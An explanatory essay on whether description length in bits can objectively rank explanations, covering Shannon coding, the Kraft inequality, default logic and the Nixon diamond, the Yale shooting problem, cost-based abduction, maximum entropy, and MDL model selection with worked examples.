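# Description length and compression as a measure of how good an explanation is

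## Scoring an explanation in bits

Description length is the number of bits (binary digits, 0 or 1) that a message takes up in an agreed code. An explanation's score is the number of bits needed to write down both the explanation and whatever it leaves open, and the explanation with the lowest score is judged best. Statisticians have chosen between models of data in this way since the late 1970s, under the name minimum description length (MDL), and logicians, philosophers of science and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed similar scores. These proposals all raise the question of whether counting bits can decide which of two explanations is better without appeal to taste.

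Choosing an explanation involves taste because the facts seldom single one out. Two accounts may fit the evidence equally well, but one person finds the first simpler, another finds the second deeper, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Formal logic has a similar problem with defaults, which are rules such as "birds fly" that hold unless there is information to the contrary. One collection of defaults may permit several incompatible sets of conclusions, called extensions, and the logic does not rank them. Giving each extension a total in bits would rank them by a sum that anyone could check.

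### Code length and probability

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender could choose from. A relay with two positions stores one bit, and each additional relay doubles the number of possible states, adding one bit. Identifying one of eight equally likely messages therefore takes 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. When some messages are more likely than others, the best code gives the likely ones shorter codewords, and an outcome of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 takes 3, and one of probability 1/1,000 takes about 10.

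Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities. When codewords follow one another without gaps, the receiver can tell where each one ends only if no codeword is the beginning of another. If one outcome has the codeword 0, no other codeword may start with 0, so that codeword uses up half of the possible binary strings. A codeword of three digits uses up an eighth, and one of L digits uses up 2^−L. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, a limit known as the Kraft inequality, and probabilities obey the same limit. A list of code lengths is therefore equivalent to a list of probabilities, apart from the rounding to whole digits, which most authors ignore.

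It follows that a code is a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before the evidence comes in. Not every outcome can have a short codeword, because shortening one means lengthening others. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to interpret a measure of complexity as a prior. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Peter Grünwald cautions that choosing a code, and so a prior, does not require believing that the data come from the matching distribution, or from any distribution at all. If they do come from one, the code that matches it gives the shortest messages on average.

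### A rule and its exceptions

A two-part description states a rule or model, then whatever the rule leaves open, and its length is the sum of both parts. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrate this with two people who have copies of the same table, except that one copy lacks the last column. The sender must transmit the missing column exactly, in as few bits as possible, using a code they agreed on in advance. The sender can either transmit every entry or group the rows by the columns both people can see, state the usual entry for each group, and list the exceptions.

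Suppose a sender has to fill in the missing colour column in a receiver's table of 1,000 ravens, of which 3 are white and the rest black. Sending the colours at one bit each takes 1,000 bits. The sender could instead say "all black except these three". The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so giving it takes log2(1,001), or about 10 bits. There are 166,167,000 ways to pick 3 birds out of 1,000, so identifying the right three takes log2 of that number, or about 27.3 bits. The exceptions therefore take about 37.3 bits, and the sender must also state the rule. If the two had agreed beforehand on a list of 1,024 equally likely rules, identifying "all black" would take another 10 bits, for a total of about 47.

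Such a scheme saves bits only when there are few exceptions. Quinlan and Rivest applied the same formula to a column of 14 entries, nine of one class and five of the other, and got 14.874 bits, slightly more than the 14 it takes to send the column directly.

Grünwald gives a counting argument against treating the saving on the ravens as a fluke. There are only two binary strings of one digit, four of two digits, and so on, so there are too few short descriptions for most data to have one. Under any code fixed before seeing the data, at most one sequence in 2^k shrinks by more than k bits. The chance that tosses of a fair coin will shrink by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. The raven column shrinks by more than 900 bits, so it is not a typical run of coin tosses.

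### What somebody had to decide first

The figures of 1,000 and 47 depend on several representation choices, which people make about vocabulary, code, prior or machine before they count any bits.

The most important of them is the baseline, the code for the plain list. Using one bit per bird amounts to a prior on which each raven is as likely to be white as black. An ornithologist who expects one raven in a hundred to be white would choose a code in which "white" takes 6.6 bits and "black" about a seventieth of a bit. The plain list then takes 34.4 bits, and "all black except these three" is longer even before the bits for the rule are counted. The ravens are as uniformly black as before, but the ornithologist's code already reflects that regularity, and the 34.4 bits don't include those needed to specify the code.

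This reversal does not require expert knowledge. Quinlan and Rivest, who credit the point to the MDL pioneer Jorma Rissanen, describe a sender who starts with no opinion and learns from each bird. After t birds, s of them white, the sender takes the probability that the next is white to be (s + 1)/(t + 2). Sent this way, the plain list takes exactly log2(1,001) + log2 C(1000,3) bits, where C(1000,3) is the number of ways to pick the three birds. This is the same 37.3 bits as before, but the message contains no rule, so the two-part description is now longer by exactly the number of bits needed to state its rule.

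The number of exceptions can also be encoded in more than one way. Ten bits is right if the sender considers every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. Grünwald describes a standard code for whole numbers that uses 2 log2 k + 1 bits for the number k, so smaller numbers take fewer bits. Shifted by one to allow for zero exceptions, it uses 5 bits for three white ravens. It takes fewer than ten bits for up to 21 exceptions and more beyond that. With this code the exceptions take 32.3 bits in all, so the rule now beats the ornithologist's list if it takes no more than about 2 bits to state.

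Suppose the 1,000 ravens are in a table of 10,000 birds of many kinds. If the table has a species column, the sender can say "ravens are black" and the receiver knows which rows are meant. Without that column or any other way to identify ravens, the sender must specify which 1,000 of the 10,000 birds the rule covers. That takes about 4,680 bits and the rule saves fewer than 1,000, so the generalisation is not worth stating in a vocabulary with no term for ravens.

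Even giving the two parts equal weight is a choice. Quinlan and Rivest turn both lengths into probabilities, with one adjustable parameter for the bits of the theory and another for the bits of the exceptions. If theory bits weigh very heavily, the best theory shrinks to a statement of the most common class. If exception bits weigh very heavily, the best theory grows until no exceptions are left, if the table allows that. They set the two weights equal and describe the setting as a choice of bias against large theories or many exceptions.

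The code must be chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise, somebody who has already seen the ravens could design a code in which this exact column of colours has the codeword "1", and so describe it in one bit. Grünwald's counting argument shows why that would be no achievement. But this rule excludes only codes chosen with hindsight. The ornithologist, the learner and the person who uses one bit per bird could all have chosen their codes in good faith before looking.

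This problem affects the part of a description that states the hypothesis more than the part that encodes the data. Grünwald argues that once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, log2(1/p) is the only reasonable length for the data part, because under any other choice the method could pick the wrong one of two hypotheses however much data came in. He finds no comparable argument for the part that states the hypothesis. A hypothesis may be long in one code and short in another, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, make the choice explicit. They score a model γ as −log π(γ) − log p(data), where p is the distribution that stands for the model and π is a distribution over the models being compared. When there are only a few models, they allow π to be uniform, so the first term is the same for every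 model and doesn't affect the comparison.

### Three senses of "objective"

Whether bits give an objective standard depends on which of three things the word means.

A score is objective within a code if everyone who adopts the code gets the same total. Any score in bits meets this standard, provided that people can compute it. Quinlan and Rivest claim only this kind of objectivity for MDL, which they use to compare decision trees (their form of theory) once somebody has settled how to encode them. This is still useful because it gives people who disagree about simplicity something specific to check. They can write down how many bits each of them would assign to a rule and see whether the difference changes which explanation wins.

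A score is objective across codes if all reasonable codes pick the same winner, even if their totals differ. The raven rule does well by this standard when the baseline is the plain list at one bit per bird. Choosing the rule from a stock of a million instead of 1,024 adds 10 bits to its total, against a lead of about 950. Under the ornithologist's baseline, that lead disappears. The result therefore depends largely on which codes count as reasonable, and a defender of the rule would have to explain why a code that reflects ordinary knowledge of birds does not. Codes built with hindsight can be ruled out, but it is hard to see how to rule out this one.

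A score is objective about the source if the best-scoring explanation identifies what actually causes the phenomenon. This is the most demanding sense of objectivity, and a short description can fail to meet it. Suppose the three white ravens owe their colour to a mutation that blocks pigment. An account of the mutation could save at most the 37.3 bits now used to list the exceptions, which is room for only four letters at the usual eight bits per letter. The true account therefore scores worse than a bare list of the three birds. It might score better on a table of millions of birds, where one statement about the gene would cover thousands of exceptions. Grünwald does not claim this kind of objectivity for MDL. He says that MDL does not need to assume any of the models is true, and that its preference for simple models is a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be sensible even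 when the process behind the data is complicated.

AI researchers have a practical reason to want such a score. Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, billions of them in a large one, and people who want to know why the network behaves as it does have to work backwards from those numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, would like to automate this work. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to set up a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains networks, until the total number of bits is as low as possible. This search needs a quantity to minimise, which descriptions like "insightful" or "deep" don't provide. ARC calls its version of the score surprise accounting. The score also helps where intuition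 is unclear, such as on whether a lookup table explains a network that has memorised facts. ARC accepts the table if no other explanation has a lower total.

A score that is objective once the code is chosen is enough to run that search. But ARC also hopes to use the resulting explanations to check that a network will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. An explanation that is merely short in the chosen code could fail there if the network's behaviour in a new situation depends on something the explanation left out.

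## Default logic: choosing between conflicting conclusions

People routinely draw conclusions that they would withdraw if they knew more. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety flies, and drops the assumption on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Deductive logic cannot represent this, because adding a premise to a deductive argument never removes a conclusion. From the late 1970s, AI researchers built "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. Reiter set out one of the best known in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979; journal version 1980). He treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn, much as ARC's heuristic explanations are estimates open to revision.

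### Extensions and the Nixon diamond

A default in Reiter's logic has the form α : M β / γ. It means anyone who believes α, and whose beliefs do not rule out β, should also believe γ. In "birds fly", α is "this is a bird", while β and γ are both "this flies". A default theory consists of a set W of ordinary facts and a set D of defaults.

*Reiter's logic for default reasoning* bases its exact definition of an extension on a proposed set of beliefs S. Let G be the smallest set that contains the facts, everything that follows deductively from its members, and the γ of every default for which α is in G and the negation of β is not in S. S is an extension if G equals S.

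Because the consistency check refers to the finished set, one has to guess an extension before checking it, and there may be several correct guesses or none. For example, a theory has no extension if its only default allows the conclusion "the shop is closed" whenever it is consistent to believe that the shop is open. If a set of beliefs lacks "closed", the default applies and the set should contain that conclusion. Adding "closed" blocks the default, which leaves nothing to support the belief.

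Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* gives the standard example of a theory with two conflicting sets of conclusions, which logicians call the Nixon diamond. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and the defaults are that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. The conclusion from whichever default is applied first blocks the other default, so the theory yields "Nixon is a pacifist" if the Quaker default comes first and "Nixon is not a pacifist" if the Republican default does.

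The definition only tests whether a set of beliefs is an extension, and both sets pass, so it cannot rank them. Reiter held that a reasoner selects one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that default logic cannot express which extension to select. They counted a sentence as inferred only if every extension contains it, which leaves nothing to conclude about Nixon except that he is a pacifist or he isn't. They did not consider this a defect in Nixon's case, since it is hard to see what else could follow from those premises.

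### Pricing the diamond in bits

A code can rank the extensions given an exception rate for each default. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of Quakers are not pacifists, 25% of Republicans are pacifists, and the two defaults hold or fail independently. Then the probabilities multiply and their code lengths in bits add.

| Conclusion | Quaker default | Republican default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
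| Pacifist | holds: 0.15 bits | fails: 2.00 bits | 2.15 bits |
| Not a pacifist | fails: 3.32 bits | holds: 0.42 bits | 3.74 bits |

"Pacifist" wins by 1.58 bits, or odds of three to one. Swapping the two rates reverses the result, and equal rates produce a tie. Neither W nor D contains these rates. The default "Quakers are pacifists" is the same whether one Quaker in ten is an exception or four in ten, so default logic cannot choose between the two conclusions by itself.

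Multiplying the rates also assumes that the two defaults are independent. This puts 70% of the probability on cases that cannot occur, in which both defaults hold or both fail for the same man. Excluding these cases shortens both totals by 1.74 bits, so the difference between them stays the same. A more serious problem is that the rates for all Quakers and all Republicans do not determine the rate for people who are both. At the rate for Quakers, 100 out of 1,000 are not pacifists. If 50 of the 1,000 are also Republicans, all 50 could be among those 100. A code based on the rate for Quaker Republicans would then use zero bits to encode "not a pacifist".

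The totals also leave out how common pacifism is. If Quakerism and Republicanism are independent among pacifists, and also among everyone else, the correct odds that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist are the Quaker odds of 9 to 1 times the Republican odds of 1 to 3, divided by the odds for the whole population. This agrees with the table when half the population is pacifist. When 80% are, the odds fall to 3 to 4, so "not a pacifist" becomes the more likely conclusion even though the two exception rates haven't changed.

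Some defaults do not express frequencies. Antoniou points out that people may adopt a default conclusion that is not the most probable, because acting on the alternative could be disastrous. His main example is the presumption of innocence. If 80% of defendants were guilty, "guilty" would take 0.32 bits to encode and "innocent" 2.32 bits, but courts should still presume innocence. The default reflects the harm of a wrongful conviction, which code length does not measure.

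### The Yale shooting problem

The diamond contains two rules that plainly conflict. Hanks and McDermott found a similar ambiguity in a case with only one default, where most people have no doubt about the right answer. They first published this example, the Yale shooting problem, in 1986, and a revised version in 1987 as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*.

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an event leaves unchanged. A deductive system can't conclude that someone is still awake after breakfast without an axiom that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep, and it would need a huge number of such axioms. John McCarthy proposed a single rule that a fact stays true after an event unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. He combined it with circumscription, a method that assumes as few abnormalities as the axioms allow.

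In the shooting problem, a man is alive, somebody loads a gun, there is a wait, and somebody then shoots the man with the gun. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills, which makes the man's being alive abnormal with respect to the shot. No axiom connects waiting with unloading. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the man dies, with one abnormality, at the shot. But the axioms also allow the gun to become unloaded during the wait and the man to live, again with one abnormality, at the wait.

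Circumscription rejects a set of abnormalities only if another candidate set is a proper subset of it. Neither of these two sets is a subset of the other, so it keeps both. Counting abnormalities doesn't help, because each set contains exactly one. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same problem arises in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic.

A code that describes the situations in order of time gives the two histories different lengths. Suppose a gun has one chance in 1,000 of becoming unloaded during a wait. Encoding that it stays loaded takes about 0.001 bits, and encoding that it becomes unloaded takes about 10. Death after a shot from a loaded gun takes 0 bits, because the axioms make it certain. The history in which the man dies therefore takes about 0.001 bits, while the one in which he lives takes about 10.

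This result depends on the choice of code, not on compression alone. A code that uses 10 bits for every abnormality makes the histories tie. The forward code gives a different answer because it uses bits only for events that the preceding situation does not already determine. The same policy could also be applied backwards from the end. "Alive" then takes almost no bits, since living people usually stay alive, and "dead" takes 10. Given that the man survived the shot, the gun cannot have been loaded, so its unloading takes no extra bits, and the history in which he lives has the shorter description. Hanks and McDermott describe the same asymmetry without using bits. Assuming normality from the earliest situation onwards produces the death, and assuming it from the latest situation backwards produces the survival.

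Describing a history backward instead of forward doesn't in itself change its code length. If two codes use the same probabilities, a history with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits under both. A backward code built from the forward probabilities would start by giving "dead" a probability of 99.9%. Causal knowledge breaks the tie. The probabilities already include the knowledge that loaded guns kill and that waiting seldom unloads them, and the code only adds up the consequences.

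Hanks and McDermott made a similar complaint about repairs to the logics. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a form of circumscription in which the user specifies the order for minimising them. These repairs give the intended answer, but Hanks and McDermott replied that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", which has to be justified on other grounds. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) proposed an alternative to time order, in which whether a situation is abnormal does not depend on how it arose.

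One advantage of probabilities over Shoham's rule is that they can account for how much time has passed. Hanks and McDermott concede that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Shoham's rule always postpones abnormalities, so it implies that the gun is still loaded however long the wait. If the gun has one chance in 1,000 of becoming unloaded each day, it is more likely to be unloaded than loaded after about 693 days.

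### Costs that add up to a probability

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it. Researchers on abduction attached numbers directly to the assumptions. *A linear constraint satisfaction approach to cost-based abduction* (Santos, 1994) describes a visitor who finds a friend's house dark and quiet. Under logic alone, any set of assumptions that implies "dark and quiet" counts as an explanation, however far-fetched, and so does simply assuming that the house is dark and quiet. Counting assumptions does not separate "no one is home" from "there is a blackout", because each explains the whole observation with one assumption.

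Cost-based abduction gives each hypothesis a cost and prefers the set that explains the observations at the lowest total cost. In Santos's example, a visitor's hypotheses are an empty house, which costs 7, a blackout (10), nothing to watch on television (6) and bad songs on the radio (3). The empty house is the preferred explanation. If the visitor had to explain only the quiet, the television and radio hypotheses together would also be enough, but their total of 9 is still higher than 7.

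In *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, Charniak and Shimony (1990) gave such costs a probabilistic meaning by proving that finding the lowest-cost explanation is equivalent to finding the most probable assignment of values in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of one entry from each table.

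A companion paper, Shimony and Charniak's *A New Algorithm for Finding MAP Assignments to Belief Networks*, contains a short proof. For every entry p in every table, the construction adds a node whose cost is −log p when it is true and 0 when it is false. Any consistent explanation makes exactly one of these nodes true for each variable. Its total cost is therefore a sum of −log p terms, which equals the negative logarithm of the product of the selected entries. That product is the probability of the whole assignment. The probability of the evidence is the same for every explanation, so the explanation with the lowest cost is the most probable one given the evidence. With logarithms to base 2, the costs are code lengths in bits. An event with probability 1 has zero cost, and an impossible event has infinite cost.

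This result makes the costs open to criticism. Read as bits, Santos's 7 means that Mary, the friend, is out on one evening in 128, and his 10 means that there is a blackout on one evening in 1,024. If Mary went out on only one evening in 2,000, her absence would take about 11 bits and the blackout would be the better explanation. People who disagree about the explanation can check how often she goes out. The theorem establishes what the costs mean, but someone still has to find their values.

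The equivalence also applies to complete assignments, so the level of detail in an explanation can change the ranking even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the gun has a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 of becoming unloaded and is never reloaded. After five years, "loaded throughout" takes 2.6 bits, while "unloaded at some point" takes about 0.25 bits and wins. But a complete history has to specify the day the gun became unloaded, and each such history takes at least 9.97 bits. The best complete history is therefore one in which the gun stays loaded, although the gun is probably not loaded. Shimony and Charniak note that their algorithm can also handle certain partial assignments, in which only some of the variables count.

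Computation is another obstacle. Charniak and Shimony proved that finding the explanation with the lowest score is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. Santos recast the search as linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum under constraints, and reported running times that grew only polynomially on typical problems. Speed matters even if the score only has to be objective within a code, because people can't agree on the best explanation if they can't find it.

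*Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* shows that a language with only independent hypotheses can represent any probabilistic knowledge that a Bayesian network can. When two things depend on each other, it recommends inventing a new hypothesis to explain the dependence. For the Nixon diamond, this might be a hypothesis about what leads some Quakers to join the Republican party. The bits would then add correctly, but somebody would have to choose the hypothesis and find its probability.

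### Maximum entropy

It would be better to derive the numbers from the defaults themselves. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, do this by combining two ideas. They read a default such as "birds fly" as a statement that the probability of an exception is at most ε, where ε shrinks towards zero. Among the distributions that satisfy all the defaults they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the average code length of an outcome:

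H(μ) = Σ μ(x) log2(1/μ(x)).

Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely, so choosing the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies the defaults adds as little as possible to the information in the defaults. The resulting inferences resemble those from minimising abnormalities.

Given a penguin and the defaults "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", Reiter's logic produces two extensions, as it does for Nixon. Under the probabilistic reading, non-flying birds have a probability of order ε, so penguins, nearly all of which do not fly, can have at most about that probability. Flying penguins are an exception within that group, so their probability is of order ε² at most. If ε is one in 1,000, a penguin that does not fly takes about 10 bits to describe and one that flies takes about 20. The more specific default therefore takes precedence without anyone having to set a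 separate penalty for violating it.

The Nixon diamond remains a tie. Swapping "Quaker" with "Republican" and "pacifist" with "not a pacifist" leaves the pair of defaults unchanged, so it also leaves the maximum-entropy distribution unchanged, and both conclusions have probability 1/2. Later versions of the method can break the tie by giving the defaults different strengths, but setting those strengths amounts to setting exception rates again.

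### Changing the vocabulary

Even where maximum entropy gives a definite answer, that answer may depend on the words available. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider an object about which nothing is known. If the only possibilities are "colourful" and "colourless", maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2, and "colourless" takes 1 bit to encode. If "colourful" is replaced with red, blue and green, treated as mutually exclusive, there are four possibilities, so "colourless" has probability 1/4 and takes 2 bits. In their opening example, red, blue and green are separate statements, each true or false, which makes eight combinations. Only one of these is colourless, so "colourless" takes 3 bits.

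In another example, we are told that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as the basic terms, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird" as the basic terms, it gives 2/3, because there are now three possibilities and two of them are birds. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits how much a change of programming language can alter a length, but it helps little when the differences are a bit or less.

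Halpern and Koller asked whether another method could avoid this dependence. They define an inference procedure as a rule that selects some or all of the probability distributions consistent with a knowledge base. Its conclusions are whatever holds in every distribution it selects. Deduction selects them all, and maximum entropy selects those with the highest entropy.

A translation f from one vocabulary to another must preserve "or" and "not". It is faithful if, for any events S and T, S implies T exactly when f(S) implies f(T), so translating neither adds nor removes logical information. A procedure is representation independent if every faithful translation leaves its conclusions unchanged.

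They prove that any such procedure is "essentially entailment" for knowledge bases that contain only certainties. If the procedure concludes that the probability of S lies strictly between a and b, then deduction already places it between a and b inclusive. From facts that are certain, the procedure can conclude only that S is certain, that S is impossible, or that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Given only that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, it could not assign any particular number of bits to "pacifist".

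For example, suppose a procedure given no information about an object assigns "colourful" a probability a, strictly between 0 and 1. Translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, so "red" must also have probability a, and so must "blue" and "green". But translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful too, so the three together must also have probability a. If the three colours are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 3a, which cannot equal a.

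The theorem does not hold for every kind of knowledge base. Halpern and Koller claimed in 1995 that it did, even for knowledge bases that state probabilities, but Manfred Jaeger showed in 1996 that they were wrong. One counterexample is a procedure that turns "the probability of S is at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise only deduces. It is representation independent but has no obvious use. The broader result needs a stronger condition called robustness. A procedure is robust if its conclusions in the old vocabulary stay the same when we add a statement that links that vocabulary to a new one without restricting the old one. Under mild assumptions about which knowledge bases the procedure can handle, every robust procedure is essentially deduction.

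Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent procedure can assume by default that unrelated matters are independent. This affects the Nixon totals of 2.15 and 3.74 bits, because calculating them requires such an assumption as well as the exception rates.

All of this applies to procedures that derive probabilities from a knowledge base. Someone who already has a prior can translate it into the new vocabulary. If "colourful" starts at 1/2, the three colours can get 1/6 each, and "colourless" still takes 1 bit. The answer changes only if someone builds a new prior from the new list of words.

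Halpern and Koller partly accept the argument that a representation should matter because choosing one encodes knowledge. Researchers in machine learning accept that generalising from data requires some bias, and the choice of vocabulary can supply it. But Halpern and Koller describe two agents that have not yet observed anything. One has sensors for temperature and motion, the other for colour and distance, and both can talk about the distance to a tree. It seems unreasonable for them to hold different beliefs about that distance, or to swap beliefs when they swap sensors.

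As a compromise, they recommend that people specify which translations should make no difference and choose priors that respect them. The list might include refining "colourful" into red, blue and green, but it would not include translating "red" as "sparrow". A procedure that starts from a set of priors and updates it in the standard way is unaffected by a translation exactly when its priors in the two vocabularies correspond. Maximum entropy meets this condition when every original possibility splits into the same number of new ones. For example, "colourless" would stay at 1 bit if there were three kinds of colourful object and three kinds of colourless object.

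Somebody still has to write the list of acceptable translations, but they can have evidence about what belongs on it. The forward code for the shooting includes testable claims about guns, and a survey could show how many Quaker Republicans are pacifists. The number of colour words in a language, however, is no evidence about whether an unseen object is colourful.

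## Minimum description length: choosing a model for data

Calculating description lengths for the Nixon diamond required exception rates, which statisticians would estimate from data. Minimum description length (MDL) helps them decide how many such adjustable numbers the data can support. In 1968 Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed comparing classifications of a set of objects by the length of the message needed to describe the objects. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*, and Grünwald and Roos describe its later development.

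In MDL, a model is a family of probability distributions. "The coin is fair" is a family with one member, while "the coin has some fixed chance θ of heads" has a member for every θ from 0 to 1. The larger family always fits at least as well because it includes the fair coin, so fit alone is not enough to choose between them. MDL assigns each family a single code and selects the family whose code describes the data in the fewest bits.

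### The cost of a parameter

Suppose 20 tosses of a coin give 14 heads. Under the fair-coin code they take 20 bits. If the code instead sets θ, the probability of heads, to 0.7, each head takes 0.51 bits and each tail 1.74, for a total of 17.6. That saves only 2.4 bits, and the sender must use some of them to tell the receiver the value of θ.

In a crude two-part code, the sender first states θ from a list that both sides agreed on in advance. Nothing about the coin determines which list to use, but the choice can change which model gives the shorter description. If the list is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, picking one of the 11 values takes 3.5 bits. The biased-coin description then takes 21.1 bits in total, which is longer than the fair-coin description. If the list is just 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, picking a value takes 1.6 bits, and the biased-coin description is the shorter one at 19.2 bits.

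One way to settle the matter is to choose the spacing between values that makes the total shortest. With a spacing of w, stating θ takes about log2(1/w) bits. Rounding θ to the nearest value on the list also makes the tosses longer to encode, by about nw²/(24 θ(1−θ) ln 2) bits on average for n tosses. A wider spacing reduces the first amount and increases the second, and their sum is smallest at

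w = √(12 θ(1−θ)/n).

For 1,000 tosses and θ = 0.7, the best spacing is about 0.05. Stating θ then takes 4.3 bits and rounding adds 0.7, for a total of 5.0. Four times as many tosses would halve the best spacing and add one bit. This total therefore grows as ½ log2 n, which is 2.2 bits for 20 tosses and 5.0 for 1,000. Intuitively, n tosses determine θ only to within about 1/√n, so only about √n values are worth distinguishing.

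With k parameters, the total becomes

log2(1/p) + (k/2) log2 n,

where p is the probability of the data under the best-fitting member of the family. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) ranks models by this sum, although statisticians usually double it and use natural logarithms. BIC leaves out a constant that does not depend on n but does depend on the family and the code. The constant makes no difference once there is enough data. With 20 tosses it can change the winner.

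### Codes without a list of values

The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code starts with the probability of each possible sequence under the θ that fits it best, so it does not need a list. For two tosses, heads-heads has probability 1 under θ = 1, and tails-tails has probability 1 under θ = 0. The two mixed sequences each have probability 1/4 under θ = 1/2. The four probabilities sum to 2.5, so the code divides each by 2.5 to get 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

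Every sequence now takes log2 2.5, or 1.32, bits more than it would if the sender could choose θ with hindsight without having to send it. Statisticians call this excess the regret. Any other code gives at least one of the four sequences a lower probability, because the total cannot exceed 1, and its regret on that sequence is larger. NML therefore has the smallest worst-case regret of any code, which is its minimax justification. This argument doesn't assume that the coin has a fixed θ. For 20 tosses the regret is 2.65 bits, which brings the total for the biased coin to 20.3 bits, slightly more than for the fair coin.

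NML removes the choice of list, but both sides must know the number of tosses before they start, because the division depends on it. For many families with unbounded outcomes, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean, the sum is infinite. The user then has to restrict the parameter's range or weight its values with what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function. The weights determine which small samples the code will compress well. Grünwald and Roos accept that choosing them often has a subjective element, and recommend using the first few observations to do it. Guarding against the worst case is also a choice, and someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair could get shorter messages on average with a different code.

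A prequential code encodes each toss using a probability predicted from the earlier tosses, so it never has to state θ. Its total length is the sum of the bits used for each toss. The learner who transmitted the raven colours one at a time used such a code, with (s + 1)/(t + 2) as the probability of the next white bird after s white birds among t. Grünwald and Roos suggest adding a half instead of one, which gives (s + ½)/(t + 1). Some addition is necessary because a learner who used the observed proportion alone would give the first tail after a run of heads a probability of zero, and encoding that tail would take infinitely many bits.

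| Code | 14 heads in 20 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 20.0 bits | 1,000.0 bits |
| Biased coin, ½ log2 n for the parameter | 19.8 | 886.3 |
| Biased coin, NML | 20.3 | 886.6 |
| Biased coin, prequential, adding a half | 20.1 | 886.6 |
| Biased coin, prequential, adding one | 19.6 | 886.1 |

At 20 tosses, two of the four biased-coin totals are lower than the fair coin's and two are not. The prequential code does not need a list of values or the number of tosses, but changing the number added from one to a half changes which coin has the lower total. The four totals lead to different choices only in close cases. With 13 heads the fair coin's total is lower than all four, and with 15 heads it is higher than all four.

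A larger lead is stronger evidence of bias. A fair coin gives a lead of K bits or more with probability at most 2^−K, by Grünwald's counting argument. A lead of 0.4 bits is therefore weak evidence, and a fair coin gives at least 14 of one side in 20 tosses about 12% of the time. At 1,000 tosses the lead is over 113 bits under every code in the table, and a fair coin would produce a lead that large less than once in 10^34 attempts.

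### The set of models

With any of these codes, we can compare only the families we have listed. Suppose the 20 tosses were 14 heads followed by six tails. The biased-coin codes above ignore order, so their totals stay near 20 bits. The family "heads up to some point, then tails" contains only 21 sequences, so identifying this one takes 4.4 bits. If we compared only the fair and biased coins, we would miss this pattern, whichever code we used.

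Listing more families makes the message longer, because it has to specify which one it uses. When the list is long, the code for this choice can determine which family is chosen. Grünwald and Roos use the example of choosing which of m measurements help to predict a quantity. They encode the number of useful measurements first, then which ones they are, as with the three white ravens. This code favours selections with few measurements. They justify it by the hope that a few will predict well enough, and don't claim that the true relationship involves only a few.

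If the data come from a source in one of a finite list of standard families, each of these MDL codes eventually selects the smallest family that contains the source, with probability 1. The Akaike information criterion, whose penalty per parameter does not grow with n, can keep choosing families that are too large, yet its predictions improve faster in some settings. Grünwald and Roos report that no method can be fully optimal at both selecting the right family and predicting, although a code that switches from a small family to a larger one partway through the data comes close.

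The results are worse when none of the families is right. In 2007 Grünwald and John Langford constructed an infinite list of wrong families from which MDL could keep failing to select the best approximation to the source, however much data came in. Later work found the same behaviour in linear regression. With a finite list MDL eventually recovers, but it may first select a very poor family even on quite large samples. The proposed repair multiplies the code length of the data by a factor, usually below 1. Standard MDL cannot determine that factor from the data, so an additional method must set it.

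### Redundant parameters

The figure of ½ log2 n bits per parameter is derived by assuming that changing any parameter changes the distribution, which is not true of neural networks. If the connection leading out of a unit has weight zero, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without affecting the output. Many settings of the weights then describe the same function, so the sender doesn't need to distinguish them.

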